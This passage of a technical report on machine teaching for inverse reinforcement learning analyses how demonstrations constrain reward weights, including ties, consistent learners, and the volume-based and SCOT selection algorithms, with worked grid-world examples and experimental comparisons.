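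With three or more features, the number of facets has no such limit. Bharti and colleagues construct a family of problems called the polygon tower, in which every feature difference points from the origin to the rim of the same circle. No direction on the rim is a sum of the others, so every distinct direction is an extreme ray. A tower with five states and six alternatives to the target action has 30 feature differences and 12 extreme rays. Later, the number of facets gives a bound on the number of demonstrations a teacher needs.

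### What happens when two actions tie

The facets are not unique when the teacher has two equally good actions, a and b, in some state s. The theorem then requires each action to be at least as good as the other, and these two inequalities combine into the equality w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) = 0.

For the earlier teacher with weights (−1, −2.539), down and left tie in the top-right cell. Every reward in the class must then satisfy 2.539w₀ − w₁ = 0 as well as w₀ ≤ 0. The class shrinks from a wedge to the ray from the origin through (−1, −2.539), which has no interior. On the line w₁ = 2.539w₀, the constraint w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 becomes −1.539w₀ ≥ 0, and 0.1w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 becomes −2.439w₀ ≥ 0. Both are equivalent to −w₀ ≥ 0, so the equality and any one of these three inequalities describe the class. The elimination procedure keeps whichever inequality it tests last.

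When w·n = 0 for every w in the class, adding any multiple of n to the vector of another constraint leaves the class unchanged, so infinitely many lists of constraints describe the same class. A teacher who matches demonstrations to the entries of one list may overlook a demonstration that gives an equivalent constraint in another form.

The cone of feature differences also has no extreme rays now, because it contains both n and −n, and hence a whole line. Bharti and colleagues' linear program then has no solution, because w·n and −w·n can't both be at least 1. They rule out this case by assuming that some weight vector makes the teacher's action strictly best in every state. Brown and Niekum's test still works, since it requires only that each expression be at least 0, but its output depends on the order of the constraints.

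Ties are also hard to detect numerically because computed Q-values have rounding errors. A program therefore needs a tolerance for counting two Q-values as equal. If it misses the tie in the example and treats down as the only optimal action, the computed class is the full 21.5-degree wedge instead of a ray.

Kim and colleagues describe the geometry of ties through occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure gives the discounted share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. The measures of all policies form a polytope, and the return is linear on it, so the measures of the optimal policies for a given reward form a face of the polytope. This face is a single corner if one measure is optimal, and an edge or a larger face if several tie. The rewards that make the teacher's policy optimal are those whose return is constant on the smallest face containing the teacher's measure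 and no higher anywhere else.

Kim and colleagues prove that any reward in the relative interior of this set (the set without its own edges) has exactly the teacher's face as its optimal policies. For the teacher with the tie, the relative interior is the ray without the origin, and every reward on it makes down and left tie, as they do for the teacher. For the teacher with weights (−1, −3), it is the wedge without its edges, the same set that a strict preference for her actions gives.

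### Continuous and unknown environments

The theorem requires a constraint for every state, and these cannot all be written down when states are continuous. Ng and Russell considered linear rewards over infinitely many states, as well as the case where only a finite set of trajectories from the policy is available. According to lecture slides from Brown University, their modified method uses constraints only from sampled states, limits the size of the weights, and penalises violations instead of forbidding them, in case no linear reward makes the policy exactly optimal. Brown and Niekum likewise propose approximating the class from a representative sample of starting states.

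The approximate class can be too large if the sample leaves out states that matter. If the sample in the grid lacks the top-right cell, the constraint with 2.539 disappears, and the strictest remaining limit on the grey weight is w₁ ≤ w₀. The wedge widens from 21.5 to 45 degrees and now includes (−1, −2). A random sample of a large environment could easily miss a few such states, and the omission can't be detected from the approximate class alone.

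If the transition probabilities are unknown, the matrix form cannot be used, and the feature counts have to be estimated from experience. The Brown University slides list Monte Carlo estimates for the values of policies, which are averages over many simulated or observed runs, and the same averages give feature counts. Brown and Niekum cite work on learning successor features without a model of the environment, including in continuous state spaces. Both approaches need data on what happens after the teacher's action and after each alternative. A learner with only a fixed set of demonstrations lacks data on the alternatives, because a good teacher never takes them. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) observe in *Offline Inverse RL* that researchers have mostly analysed how to estimate the full set of feasible rewards in the online setting, where the learner can collect data from the environment.

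Errors in the counts tilt the constraints. In the grid, estimating the ratio as more than 3 instead of 2.539 would exclude the teacher's own weights, (−1, −3). Such errors tend to make the class too small, whereas missing states make it too large. If noise turns the twelve copies of −w₀ ≥ 0 into twelve slightly different constraints, their intersection keeps the strictest ones, including any that are strict only because of the noise. With three or more features, noise can also split one facet into several that are almost parallel, and a teacher who tries to convey every facet would then use demonstrations to teach differences that don't exist.

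## Working out what each demonstration tells the learner

A teacher can convey the facets of the behavioural equivalence class only by acting, so the next step is to work out which constraints each demonstration carries. Brown and Niekum restrict the theorem for a whole policy to the states that the learner sees. If the teacher takes action a in state s, the learner gets the inequalities that compare a with each alternative action in s. This gives up to |A| − 1 distinct constraints, or up to three in the grid, because two alternatives can lead to the same inequality, as up and right do in the top-right cell. A trajectory gives the union of the constraints from its steps. Cakmak and Lopes pool the state-action pairs from all trajectories before computing anything, so neither the order of the pairs nor their grouping into trajectories affects the result.

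These constraints all come from the list that defines the class, so the weights that a demonstration leaves possible always include the whole class. By this calculation, a set of demonstrations is a teaching set once its constraints include every facet of the class.

### Informative and uninformative starting cells

The table shows the constraints that each possible trajectory in the grid places on the reward weights, with redundant constraints removed. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lee, Admoni and Simmons measure how informative a demonstration is by the area of the unit sphere of weights that remains consistent with it. With two features, the sphere is a circle and the area becomes an angle.

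| Starting cell | Trajectory | Constraints | Angle left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | up | w₀ ≤ 0 | 180° |
| Top middle (grey) | left | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ | 84.3° |
| Bottom middle | left, up | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ w₀ | 45° |
| Bottom right | left, left, up | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ w₀ | 45° |
| Top right | down, left, left, up | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ | 21.5° |

Brown and Niekum's example of a weak demonstration is the trajectory with the 45-degree result. It shows that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. It is also consistent with the reward of the learner with weights (−1, −2), which walks through the grey cell from the top right. A trajectory from the top right narrows the possible rewards to exactly the behavioural equivalence class.

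The top right is informative because the teacher is close to indifferent there. Going left instead of down would lower its return by only 0.4149, whereas going up instead of left from the bottom middle would lower it by 1.8. Dividing each loss by the length of n, the difference in feature counts, gives the distance from the teacher's weights to the boundary of the constraint. That distance is about 0.17 in the top right and 1.41 in the bottom middle. A closer boundary rules out more of the wrong weights.

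Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm finds such places automatically. On a map with one goal and two terrains with equal penalties, it starts the demonstration at the furthest cell from which both routes are equally long. When one terrain has a higher penalty, the start moves to the point where the extra length of one route balances the extra penalty of the other. On a map with two equally good goals, the best starting points are around the midpoint between them. One trajectory isn't enough there, because the learner could explain it as an attempt to avoid the other goal.

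### Starting state, length and number of runs

A teacher chooses a demonstration's starting state, how many steps to show and, if its policy is stochastic, which of several possible runs to show. Brown and Niekum's algorithm generates candidate demonstrations by running the optimal policy m times for H steps from every possible starting state. With H = 1, each candidate is a single state-action pair.

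Adding steps can only add constraints, but the new constraints may be redundant. The full trajectory from the top right has four pairs and gives twelve constraints, only three of them different, and its first pair already gives both facets. The other three pairs appear to be wasted if the teacher is minimizing the number of pairs, but they don't add to the total if it is minimizing the number of trajectories.

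For a deterministic policy, Brown and Niekum set m to 1. A stochastic policy needs more runs, because different runs can show different optimal actions. For the teacher with weights (−1, −2.539), down and left tie in the top right, so a run that goes down gives one of the two inequalities that make up the tie, and a run that goes left gives the other. If the teacher picks each action with probability one half, five runs all begin with the same action one time in sixteen, and the list of candidates then lacks one of the inequalities. Cakmak and Lopes handle stochastic policies by choosing the starting state that is most informative on average, then sampling several trajectories from it and keeping the best.

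### The teacher's later behaviour

Both papers compute the constraints from feature counts that assume the teacher's policy is followed after the first action. A learner that has seen only one state-action pair doesn't know that policy.

Such a learner can only check whether the demonstrated action would be optimal under each candidate weight vector w. To do this, it must work out the best policy for w after each action, which may differ from the teacher's policy. Both policies give the same result when w is in the class, because the teacher's policy is then optimal for w, but the results can differ for the weights outside the class that the teacher wants to rule out.

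For example, by the teacher's calculation, the pair "down from the top right" gives both facets and so teaches the whole class. (The grid calculations in the rest of this section are original to this report.) But suppose the weights are (1, 0), which reward white cells and make grey worth nothing. An agent with this reward does best by staying on white cells and never ending the episode. It can do this by going down or by repeatedly bumping into the wall, for a return of 10, whereas going left through the grey cell gives at most 9.1. Down is therefore optimal, tied with up and right, so a consistent learner keeps (1, 0) even though these weights lie outside the class.

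The teacher wrongly expects the pair to rule out the weights (1, 0) because it compares going down with bumping into the wall once and then taking the detour. The delay adds 0.5905 to the discounted count of white cells, so the teacher concludes that white cells can't be rewarding. But a learner with the weights (1, 0) would not complete the detour, so the delay makes no difference to it.

The next table compares the two calculations for every pair the teacher can show.

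| State-action pair | Teacher's calculation | What a consistent learner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Top right, down | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ (21.5°) | w₁ ≤ w₀, w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ (156.5°) |
| Bottom middle, left | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ w₀ (45°) | w₁ ≤ w₀ (180°) |
| Bottom right, left | w₀ ≤ 0 (180°) | every weight vector (360°) |
| Top middle, left | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ (84.3°) | the same (84.3°) |
| Bottom left, up | w₀ ≤ 0 (180°) | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 0 (90°) |

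Going left from the bottom right rules out nothing. Left and up both lead to a cell next to the grey one, so a learner that prefers grey could choose either, and a learner that prefers white could move to any white cell.

The learner can infer more from seeing the teacher go up from the bottom left than the teacher calculates. If the teacher deviates there and then resumes its own policy, it never enters the grey cell, so the constraint it calculates doesn't involve grey. But under the weights (−1, 1), walking to the grey cell and staying there is better than ending the episode. Since the teacher ended the episode, the learner can rule those weights out.

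Adding this pair to "down from the top right" fixes the teaching set. Under (1, 0), going up from the bottom left returns 1.9 and staying put returns 10, so the pair rules out those weights and all others that make white rewarding. The remaining weights are exactly those in the class. A single pair isn't enough, because only "down from the top right" rules out (−1, −2), and it doesn't rule out (1, 0). The teaching dimension of this reward for a consistent learner is therefore two state-action pairs, although the teacher's calculation gives one.

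### Complete trajectories

One trajectory is enough either way, because the one from the top right contains both pairs. But the learner needs its final step, which ends the episode, even though that step looked redundant in the teacher's calculation. If the teacher stops after three steps, the learner again keeps (1, 0).

This holds for complete trajectories in general. If the demonstrations cover every state that the teacher can reach from the states it demonstrates, then under any weights w that the learner keeps, each demonstrated action is optimal and leads to another state where the learner has seen an optimal action. Following the teacher from any demonstrated state therefore earns the highest possible return under w, so the value of each demonstrated action is w·μ(s, a). Taking another action b and then following the teacher can't earn more than taking b and then acting optimally for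 w, which is no better than taking the demonstrated action. So w satisfies every constraint that the teacher computed.

So if complete trajectories teach the class according to the teacher's calculation, they also teach it to any consistent learner. The calculation may overestimate how many trajectories are needed, since it can miss constraints such as w₁ ≤ 0 above, but it never underestimates. In a random environment, a single run does not meet the condition if the teacher could have ended up in states that the run did not visit.

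### Learners that are not misled by the single pair

Brown and Niekum's half-space assumption is that a learner given the pair (s, a) enforces Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, b) for every action b. They prove that several standard learners do this when the demonstrations contain no errors.

Brown and Niekum's Lemma 1 covers Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to every reward. It models the teacher as choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where β sets how reliably the teacher chooses the best action. As β grows without limit, the probability of the demonstrated action goes to zero exactly when some other action is better. They extend the result to maximum-likelihood IRL, which picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, and to policy matching, which looks for a reward whose policy agrees with the demonstrated actions.

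In the lemma, Q* is the optimal Q-function under the candidate reward, so the lemma shows that these learners rule out the weights that a consistent learner would. It does not show that they enforce the constraints computed from the teacher's feature counts, which Brown and Niekum's guarantee for their teaching algorithm requires. For complete trajectories, this follows from the argument above, but it does not follow for single pairs.

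In the grid, a maximum-likelihood learner nevertheless needs only the one pair. Under (1, 0), three actions tie in the top right, so the probability of going down can't exceed one third. Under the teacher's weights, down is the only best action, and its probability approaches one as β grows. The learner therefore prefers weights that make down strictly best, which are exactly the weights inside the class. A learner that reads a demonstration as a strict preference reaches the same result. Policy matching does too, if it spreads its choices evenly over tied actions.

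A Bayesian learner that uses its whole distribution over rewards does worse. Suppose it starts with every direction of w equally likely and β is very large. After seeing the pair, it gives full weight to each direction in the 21.5 degrees inside the class, and one third of that weight to each direction in the 135 degrees where white is rewarding and grey is worth less than white. About 32 per cent of its belief is then inside the class. Its average weights point in the direction (1, −1.2), so if it plans with them, it stays on white cells forever. If it plans with the most probable reward instead, it behaves like the teacher.

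Maximum likelihood does not always solve the problem, because weights outside the class can also make the demonstrated action strictly best. For example, suppose a building's right-hand door leads through one puddle to an exit, while its left-hand door leads to a dry hall with two exits, one dry and the other across three puddles. The only feature is the number of puddles, and the teacher's weight on it is −1, so the teacher takes the left-hand door and then the dry exit. The teacher calculates that the state-action pair "take the left-hand door" is enough, because it shows that zero puddles is at least as good as one.

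A learner that sees only this pair can't tell whether the teacher is avoiding one puddle or heading for three. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the first puddle behind the right-hand door at step 1, the left-hand door is better by 0.9 if the puddle weight is −1 and by about 1.3 if it is +1. A maximum-likelihood learner that considers weights between −1 and 1 therefore picks +1 and walks through all three puddles, unless the teacher also demonstrates taking the dry exit.

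Such cases may be rare in practice. In Brown and Niekum's random 9 × 9 grids, a maximum-likelihood learner taught with selected single pairs chose a wrong action in only 0.667 per cent of states. This result covers only those grids and that learner, so it doesn't show that the same pairs would teach every consistent learner.

### Rewards compatible with partly observed behaviour

Lazzati and colleagues study what a learner can infer when it sees an expert act only in the states the expert visits. They call the set of rewards compatible with the expert the feasible set. Earlier definitions of this set required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, but theirs includes every reward under which the expert has the highest possible return from where episodes start. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they prove that a reward is in this set exactly when, in each visited state, the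 expert's action is at least as good as every alternative, whatever policy is followed in the unvisited states.

The teacher's calculation uses only its own actions in the unvisited states, which accounts for the extra constraint from the bottom-left cell. One way of completing the policy is to go up from the bottom middle and then stay in the grey cell. Going right from the bottom left would then earn 1.9w₀ + 8.1w₁, compared with 1.9w₀ for going up, so w₁ can't be positive.

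If every episode starts in the bottom left, the learner needs to know only this, and one pair is enough to teach the task. Lazzati and colleagues argue that actions elsewhere are then irrelevant, because the learner never reaches those states. A teacher who wants the right behaviour from all five cells still needs the pair from the top right.

They also consider a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to estimate them from data. Where data are missing, it can compute only an inner set of rewards, compatible with the expert under every environment that fits the data, and an outer set, compatible under at least one. When the only data come from a deterministic expert, the inner set contains only reward functions that give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in that state. One such function gives 0 for copying the expert and −1 for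 anything else, which amounts to imitation and doesn't explain why the expert acts as it does. The grid learner avoids this problem because it knows where every move leads.

Kim and colleagues ask when an additional demonstrator shrinks the set of compatible rewards, allowing a separate reward for every state-action pair. The set always shrinks if the new demonstrator is optimal and visits any state-action pair that no earlier demonstrator visited. This is because the set previously included a reward that gives the same positive value to every pair seen so far and zero to the rest. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under that reward, but the new one is not, so the new demonstrator rules it out.

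But with a linear reward, a demonstration in a new state may teach the learner nothing, because a learner with two weights can't express a separate reward for each pair. In the grid, showing the move left from the bottom right adds nothing to what the learner knows, however few pairs it has seen.

### Comparing with what the learner expects

Lee and colleagues change the comparison itself. They sample weight vectors that the learner might currently believe, compute the best policy π_w for each, and compare it with the teacher's policy from the first state s of the trajectory. Each sample gives the constraint

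w·(μ_π(s) − μ_π_w(s)) ≥ 0,

where μ_π(s) is the feature count of the teacher's policy from s. In the grid, suppose that the learner might believe either (1, 0) or (−1, −2). The best policy for (1, 0) stays on white cells forever, and comparing it with the teacher's trajectory from the top right gives w₀ ≤ 0. The best policy for (−1, −2) goes through the grey cell, and the comparison gives w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. These are the two facets. The price is that the teacher has to solve the MDP again for every sampled belief, whereas Brown and Niekum solve it once.

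Lee and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that loses 3 for mud and 1 for each action. A person who has seen it take two extra steps to avoid one patch of mud may expect it to take four extra steps to avoid two patches. When the robot goes straight through, the person learns that mud is less bad than they thought. The standard calculation leaves out the long detour because it changes one action and then returns to the robot's own policy. One of its alternatives therefore avoids the mud at first and goes through it later, which no reward in that domain would produce. Lee and colleagues conclude that the standard calculation can overvalue a demonstration by including alternatives that nobody has in mind, or undervalue it by leaving out the one the person has in mind.

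They tested the idea online with 216 people, who watched a robot's trajectories in three domains and then predicted its behaviour in new situations. On difficult tests, people were right 44 per cent of the time when the demonstrations took their likely expectations into account, and 37 per cent of the time with the standard calculation. On easy tests, the figures were 83 and 90 per cent. Overall there was no significant difference, and people found the new demonstrations more tiring to follow. The study is weak evidence about the gap in the grid, because both methods assumed that people already knew that each action has a cost. A grid learner that knew white cells to be costly would rule out (1, 0) without any demonstration, and would need only the single pair from the top right.

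In the later *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), the teacher represents the person's beliefs as a collection of sampled rewards and updates it after each demonstration and test. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) also defines constraints by comparison with the best policy for weights the learner might hold. Tests make the comparison more reliable because a wrong answer shows directly what the person expected. The 2024 method turns each wrong answer into a constraint that the robot's true behaviour is at least as good as the behaviour the person predicted.

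## Choosing demonstrations by volume and by set cover

A teacher who knows which weights each demonstration rules out still has to choose which demonstrations to give. Ranking them individually isn't enough, because two informative demonstrations may rule out the same weights. Checking every possible set is impractical. A 9 × 9 grid with one candidate demonstration per cell has 2⁸¹ possible sets, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, and Brown and Niekum point out that a brute-force search would have to solve an IRL problem for each.

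The two main algorithms avoid this search by choosing greedily. At each step, the teacher adds the demonstration that contributes the most new information, and never removes it. Cakmak and Lopes measure this contribution by the volume of weights the demonstration rules out, and Brown and Niekum measure it by how many facets of the behavioural equivalence class it conveys.

### Counting the weights that remain

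The region of weights that the demonstrations leave possible shrinks as the learner becomes more certain of the reward. Cakmak and Lopes use the volume of this region to measure the learner's uncertainty, and they estimate it by sampling. A teacher can carry out their method, which Brown and Niekum call uncertainty volume minimization, as follows.

1. Compute the teacher's policy and its discounted feature counts.
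2. Choose a limit M for the size of a weight, and draw N weight vectors at random from the cube in which every weight lies between −M and M.
3. From each possible starting state, follow the policy for a fixed number of steps and work out the constraints that the trajectory gives.
4. For each trajectory, count the sampled vectors that satisfy its constraints as well as those of all the demonstrations chosen so far.
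5. Add the trajectory that leaves the fewest vectors.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the fraction of vectors that remain is below a threshold ε.

The limit M does not affect the fractions. The boundary of every constraint passes through the origin, so enlarging the cube enlarges the allowed region in the same proportion.

Neither paper runs its algorithm on the six-cell grid, but the grid is small enough to run both by hand. The table gives the share of the square between −1 and 1 that each trajectory leaves possible. One column is for the usual teacher, with weights (−1, −3), and the other is for a teacher with weights (−1, −2), who acts the same except for going through the grey cell from the top right.

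| Starting cell | Share left by teacher (−1, −3) | Share left by teacher (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 50% | 50% |
| Top middle (grey) | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Bottom middle | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Bottom right | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Top right | 4.9% | 18.8% |

The teacher with weights (−1, −3) starts its demonstration at the top right, leaving about 492 of every 10,000 sampled vectors. No other trajectory lowers the count, because the remaining region already equals the class. The class covers 6 per cent of all directions but only 4.9 per cent of the square, because the square extends furthest from the origin at its corners and the class lies near the middle of one side.

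The teacher with weights (−1, −2) needs two trajectories. The first starts in the bottom middle or bottom right and shows that grey is no better than white. The second starts in the top right and shows that grey is at most 2.539 times as bad as white. Together they reduce the share of weights still possible to 7.6 per cent, the size of her class, 2.539w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ w₀.

### Four navigation tasks

Cakmak and Lopes tested their method on two maps, one with a single goal and two terrains and the other with two goals. Every square had one of three features. The terrains had equal penalties in Task 1 and unequal penalties in Task 2, and the goals had equal rewards in Task 3 and unequal rewards in Task 4.

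For each task, Cakmak and Lopes compared the selected demonstrations with demonstrations from random starting states. The teacher followed the optimal policy in both cases, so only the starting states differed. The learner used policy matching, and its score was the percentage of its actions that agreed with the teacher's. With random starting states, the learner needed on average about 16 times as many demonstrations to reach a similar score in Tasks 1 and 2, and about 8 times as many in Tasks 3 and 4. A single selected trajectory was enough in Tasks 1 and 2, so the random set there must have had around 16.

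These ratios depend on the maps. A trajectory that starts near the goal reveals little about the terrain, and only a few squares on these maps offer a close choice between two routes. If most squares did, choosing starting states at random would be less of a disadvantage. Tasks 2 and 4, where the weights were less balanced, were also harder to teach than Tasks 1 and 3.

Cakmak and Lopes then tested how well people choose starting states. They recruited 80 people online and had each teach one of the four tasks. When a participant clicked on a square, the program drew the best path from it, so nobody could demonstrate a wrong path. Half of the participants also received advice, based on the algorithm, to show every type of terrain and to start where the alternative routes are also good, because a path teaches little if its alternatives are obviously bad.

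With the advice, 17 of 40 people chose an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 5 of 40 without it. The biggest improvement was in Task 2, where the average share of weights left possible fell from 54 to 30 per cent. The algorithm's single trajectory left 0.06 per cent. Each group had only ten people, and the results table shows a significant difference at the 5 per cent level only in Task 2, although the paper's text attributes it to Task 3. Typical mistakes were assuming that the longest path is the most informative, starting very close to the goal, and stopping after too few demonstrations.

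### Three problems with volume

Brown and Niekum criticize the method for its stopping rule, for its estimates of volume and for how it handles ties.

The threshold ε limits the volume of the remaining weights, not the policy loss. A small region can contain a reward that leads to high policy loss, and a large one may contain only rewards that lead to the right behaviour. The right threshold also differs between tasks, since the algorithm's demonstrations left 16 per cent of the weights in Task 1 and 0.06 per cent in Task 2.

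The same thing happens in the grid. With a threshold of 6 per cent, the teacher with weights (−1, −3) finishes after one trajectory. The teacher with weights (−1, −2) never finishes, because her class takes up 7.6 per cent of the square. If she raises the threshold to 15 per cent, she stops after the trajectory from the bottom middle. A learner could still settle on (−1, −3), take the detour from the top right and lose 0.4851 under the teacher's reward. Brown and Niekum avoided the problem in their experiments by removing the threshold and stopping when no further demonstration lowered the estimate.

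This rule depends on the estimate being good, and with many features it isn't. If the demonstrations reveal only the sign of each weight, the region left possible is 1/2ᵏ of the cube, where k is the number of features. That is 1 in 256 with eight features and about 1 in a million with twenty, where a million samples would leave roughly one vector. Once no samples are left, every further demonstration appears to add nothing, and the teacher stops. Even before that, the estimate misses the contribution of any demonstration that removes only a part of the region containing no samples.

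Both errors make the teacher stop too early. Real classes can also be much narrower than in this example. In Task 2, which has three features, the trajectory left about 1/1,700 of the cube, whereas knowing the three signs would leave 1/8. Brown and Niekum note that computing the volume exactly is #P-hard, so no known method does it efficiently as the number of features grows.

Exact ties cause a different failure. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the two opposite inequalities leave only a flat slice of the space, which has zero volume. The estimate drops to zero and the teacher stops, even if the learner still has more to learn.

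In the six-cell grid this does no harm. The teacher with weights (−1, −2.539) shows both the detour and the short route from the top right, which leaves only the correct direction. If the map also had a red cell elsewhere, the tie between the two routes would give no information about red, but the volume would still be zero. In an example of this kind from Brown and Niekum, the algorithm reports complete certainty although the learner has no evidence about how red and grey cells compare, and the teacher never demonstrates the top-right starting state.

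A teacher that chooses at random among optimal actions runs into this problem as soon as one of its trajectories passes through a tied state. The best next demonstration is then always one that shows the other action, because it reduces the estimate to zero. The exception is a tie between two routes with identical feature counts, where both inequalities are 0 ≥ 0 and rule out nothing. Even then, rounding errors can leave differences that a program wrongly treats as two opposite constraints.

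Brown and Niekum considered repairing the estimate with hit-and-run sampling, which moves a point around inside the region by random steps, but they replaced the volume altogether. Hit-and-run sampling needs long runs to cover the region evenly, and it still assumes that the region has an interior. Another option, letting the teacher show only one action in each state, avoids ties but not the difficulty with many features.

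### Covering the facets

A set of demonstrations is complete when it rules out every weight vector outside the class. Bharti and colleagues treat the corresponding problem for learners that copy a policy as a set cover problem, where the goal is to choose the fewest sets from a list that together contain every element. The elements here are the wrong weight vectors, and each demonstration covers the ones it rules out. There are infinitely many wrong weight vectors, and the volume method in effect replaces them with a random sample.

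The facets of the class are an exact replacement, and there are only finitely many of them to cover. Bharti and colleagues use extreme rays in the same way. Brown and Niekum's algorithm for rewards is called Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT).

1. Compute the teacher's policy and its discounted feature counts, and list the constraints that define the class.
2. Scale every constraint to unit length and remove the redundant ones by linear programming. The constraints that remain are the list to cover.
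3. From each possible starting state, follow the policy for H steps to get a candidate trajectory. If the policy is stochastic, do this m times.
4. Work out the constraints that each candidate gives, scale them to unit length, and mark the entries on the list that appear among them.
5. Add the candidate that covers the most entries not yet covered.
6. Repeat step 5 until every entry is covered.

For the grid teacher with weights (−1, −3), the list contains two inequalities, −w₀ ≥ 0 and 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0. The trajectory from the top right covers both, so the algorithm stops after one step. For the teacher with weights (−1, −2), the inequalities are w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 and w₁ − 2.539w₀ ≥ 0. Trajectories from the bottom middle and bottom right cover the first, and only the trajectory from the top right covers the second, so this teacher needs two demonstrations. The algorithm uses no threshold in either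 case.

SCOT also handles a teacher who has a tie. The two opposite inequalities are separate entries on its list, so it keeps going until it has one run that goes down from the top right and one that goes left. If the map had a red cell, any facets involving red would still be on the list.

The two algorithms can choose demonstrations in a different order, because SCOT gives every facet the same importance. For the teacher with weights (−1, −2), SCOT's first step is a tie between the trajectories from the top right, bottom middle and bottom right, since each covers one facet. The volume method picks one from the bottom row, which is the better choice if the teacher has time for only one demonstration. A learner that has seen only the trajectory from the top right may believe (−1, −0.5), go through the grey cell from the bottom middle and lose 0.9. A learner that has seen only the trajectory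 from the bottom middle and settles on (−1, −3) loses 0.4851, and only when it starts from the top right. Once the demonstrations cover every facet, their order does not affect what the learner can infer.

As written, SCOT stops only if the candidates can cover the whole list of constraints. Brown and Niekum prove that it always terminates by arguing that every constraint comes from an optimal state-action pair and that the teacher will eventually have shown every such pair. This argument holds only if each relevant state appears in some candidate. If episodes in the grid can start only in the bottom row, the teacher never visits the top-right cell and no candidate covers the constraint with 2.539, so the loop in the published pseudocode would run forever.

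*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) describes the algorithm in a way that avoids this. The algorithm collects the constraints from all the demonstrations the teacher could give and removes the redundant ones. Every remaining constraint comes from some demonstration, so the teacher can always cover the whole list. These constraints may be weaker than those of the full class, but they omit only what the teacher cannot show.

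SCOT also assumes that a learner can compute the teacher's constraints. With H = 1, it selects the single pair "down from the top right" for the teacher with weights (−1, −3), although a consistent learner needs two pairs. Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, object that to build the constraints as both algorithms do, the learner must know the teacher's policy or at least be able to sample from it. Their own learner doesn't need that policy. It looks for state values such that every demonstrated action leads to next states worth at least a fixed margin more than those the alternative actions lead to. It takes the highest such values within a limit on the size of the reward, then computes the rewards from them.

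### A comparison on random grids

Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random 9 × 9 grids. Each cell had one of eight features, the discount factor was 0.95, and each demonstration was a single state-action pair. A learner used 10,000 steps of random sampling to search for the reward that made the chosen pairs most likely, then planned with that reward. Brown and Niekum measured the learner's policy loss and the percentage of cells in which it chose a suboptimal action. The averages below also cover randomly chosen pairs and a version of SCOT that does not remove redundant constraints. The time is the running time of the teaching algorithm.

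| Method | Pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10,000 samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT with redundant constraints | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.617% | 12.4 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.667% | 0.965 |
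| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.000 |

With ten million samples, the volume method took almost three hours per grid, while SCOT took under a second and selected about twice as many pairs. The volume method's learner chose a wrong action in about 15 of the 81 cells, while SCOT's learner did so in about one cell for every two grids. More samples helped because the volume method then selected more pairs, but a thousandfold increase in samples raised the number of pairs only from 3.85 to 8.45.

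The experiment is good evidence that the volume method stops too early with eight features. It doesn't show that the method picks bad pairs, because its sets were always much smaller than SCOT's. A fairer test of its choices would give both algorithms the same number of pairs. Stopping too early is less serious with few features, and Cakmak and Lopes's tasks had only three.

Brown and Niekum tested how the number of features affects the number of demonstrations each method selects, using a 6 × 6 grid, a million samples and 30 runs. The teacher showed only one action per state, so ties could not affect the results. SCOT selected more demonstrations as the number of features grew. The number selected by the volume method levelled off and then fell slightly, and with ten or more features it was consistently too low.

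Removing redundant constraints reduced SCOT's set from 66.74 pairs to 17.16. Without this step, the teacher demonstrates more than 80 per cent of the grid. With the extra 50 or so pairs, the learner's error rate was 0.617 per cent instead of 0.667, a difference that Brown and Niekum attribute to chance in the learner's search. The remaining error probably comes from that search too, since nearly four times as much data didn't remove it.

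The most revealing comparison is with random pairs, which appears only in the paper's appendix. Brown and Niekum drew 20 pairs for each grid. The table's average of 17.7 is about what one would expect if they drew with replacement and counted repeated pairs once, because 20 draws from 81 cells give 17.8 different cells on average. The random sets were therefore almost the same size as SCOT's. The learner chose wrong actions in about 8 cells after random pairs and about 0.5 cells after SCOT's, but its policy loss after random pairs was only 0.015, which is 15 times the loss after SCOT's pairs and 1/37 of the loss after the best run of the volume method.

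After random pairs, the learner seems to make mainly mistakes that lose little reward. For each percentage point of wrong actions, it lost about 0.0015 in reward after random pairs and about 0.03 after the volume method's pairs. This fits the geometry of the constraints. Random pairs teach the large differences between features, which affect the choice in many cells. The facets they miss tend to matter where the teacher is nearly indifferent, so a wrong action there loses little reward.

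How much a teacher gains from SCOT therefore depends on the standard of success. If the learner must behave exactly as the teacher does, SCOT cuts the errors by a factor of 15. If a policy loss of 0.02 is acceptable, random pairs are good enough on average, and the teacher does not need SCOT. Cakmak and Lopes's ratios of 16 and 8 are also based on the percentage of matching actions, the measure that most favors careful selection. The ratios might have been smaller for policy loss.

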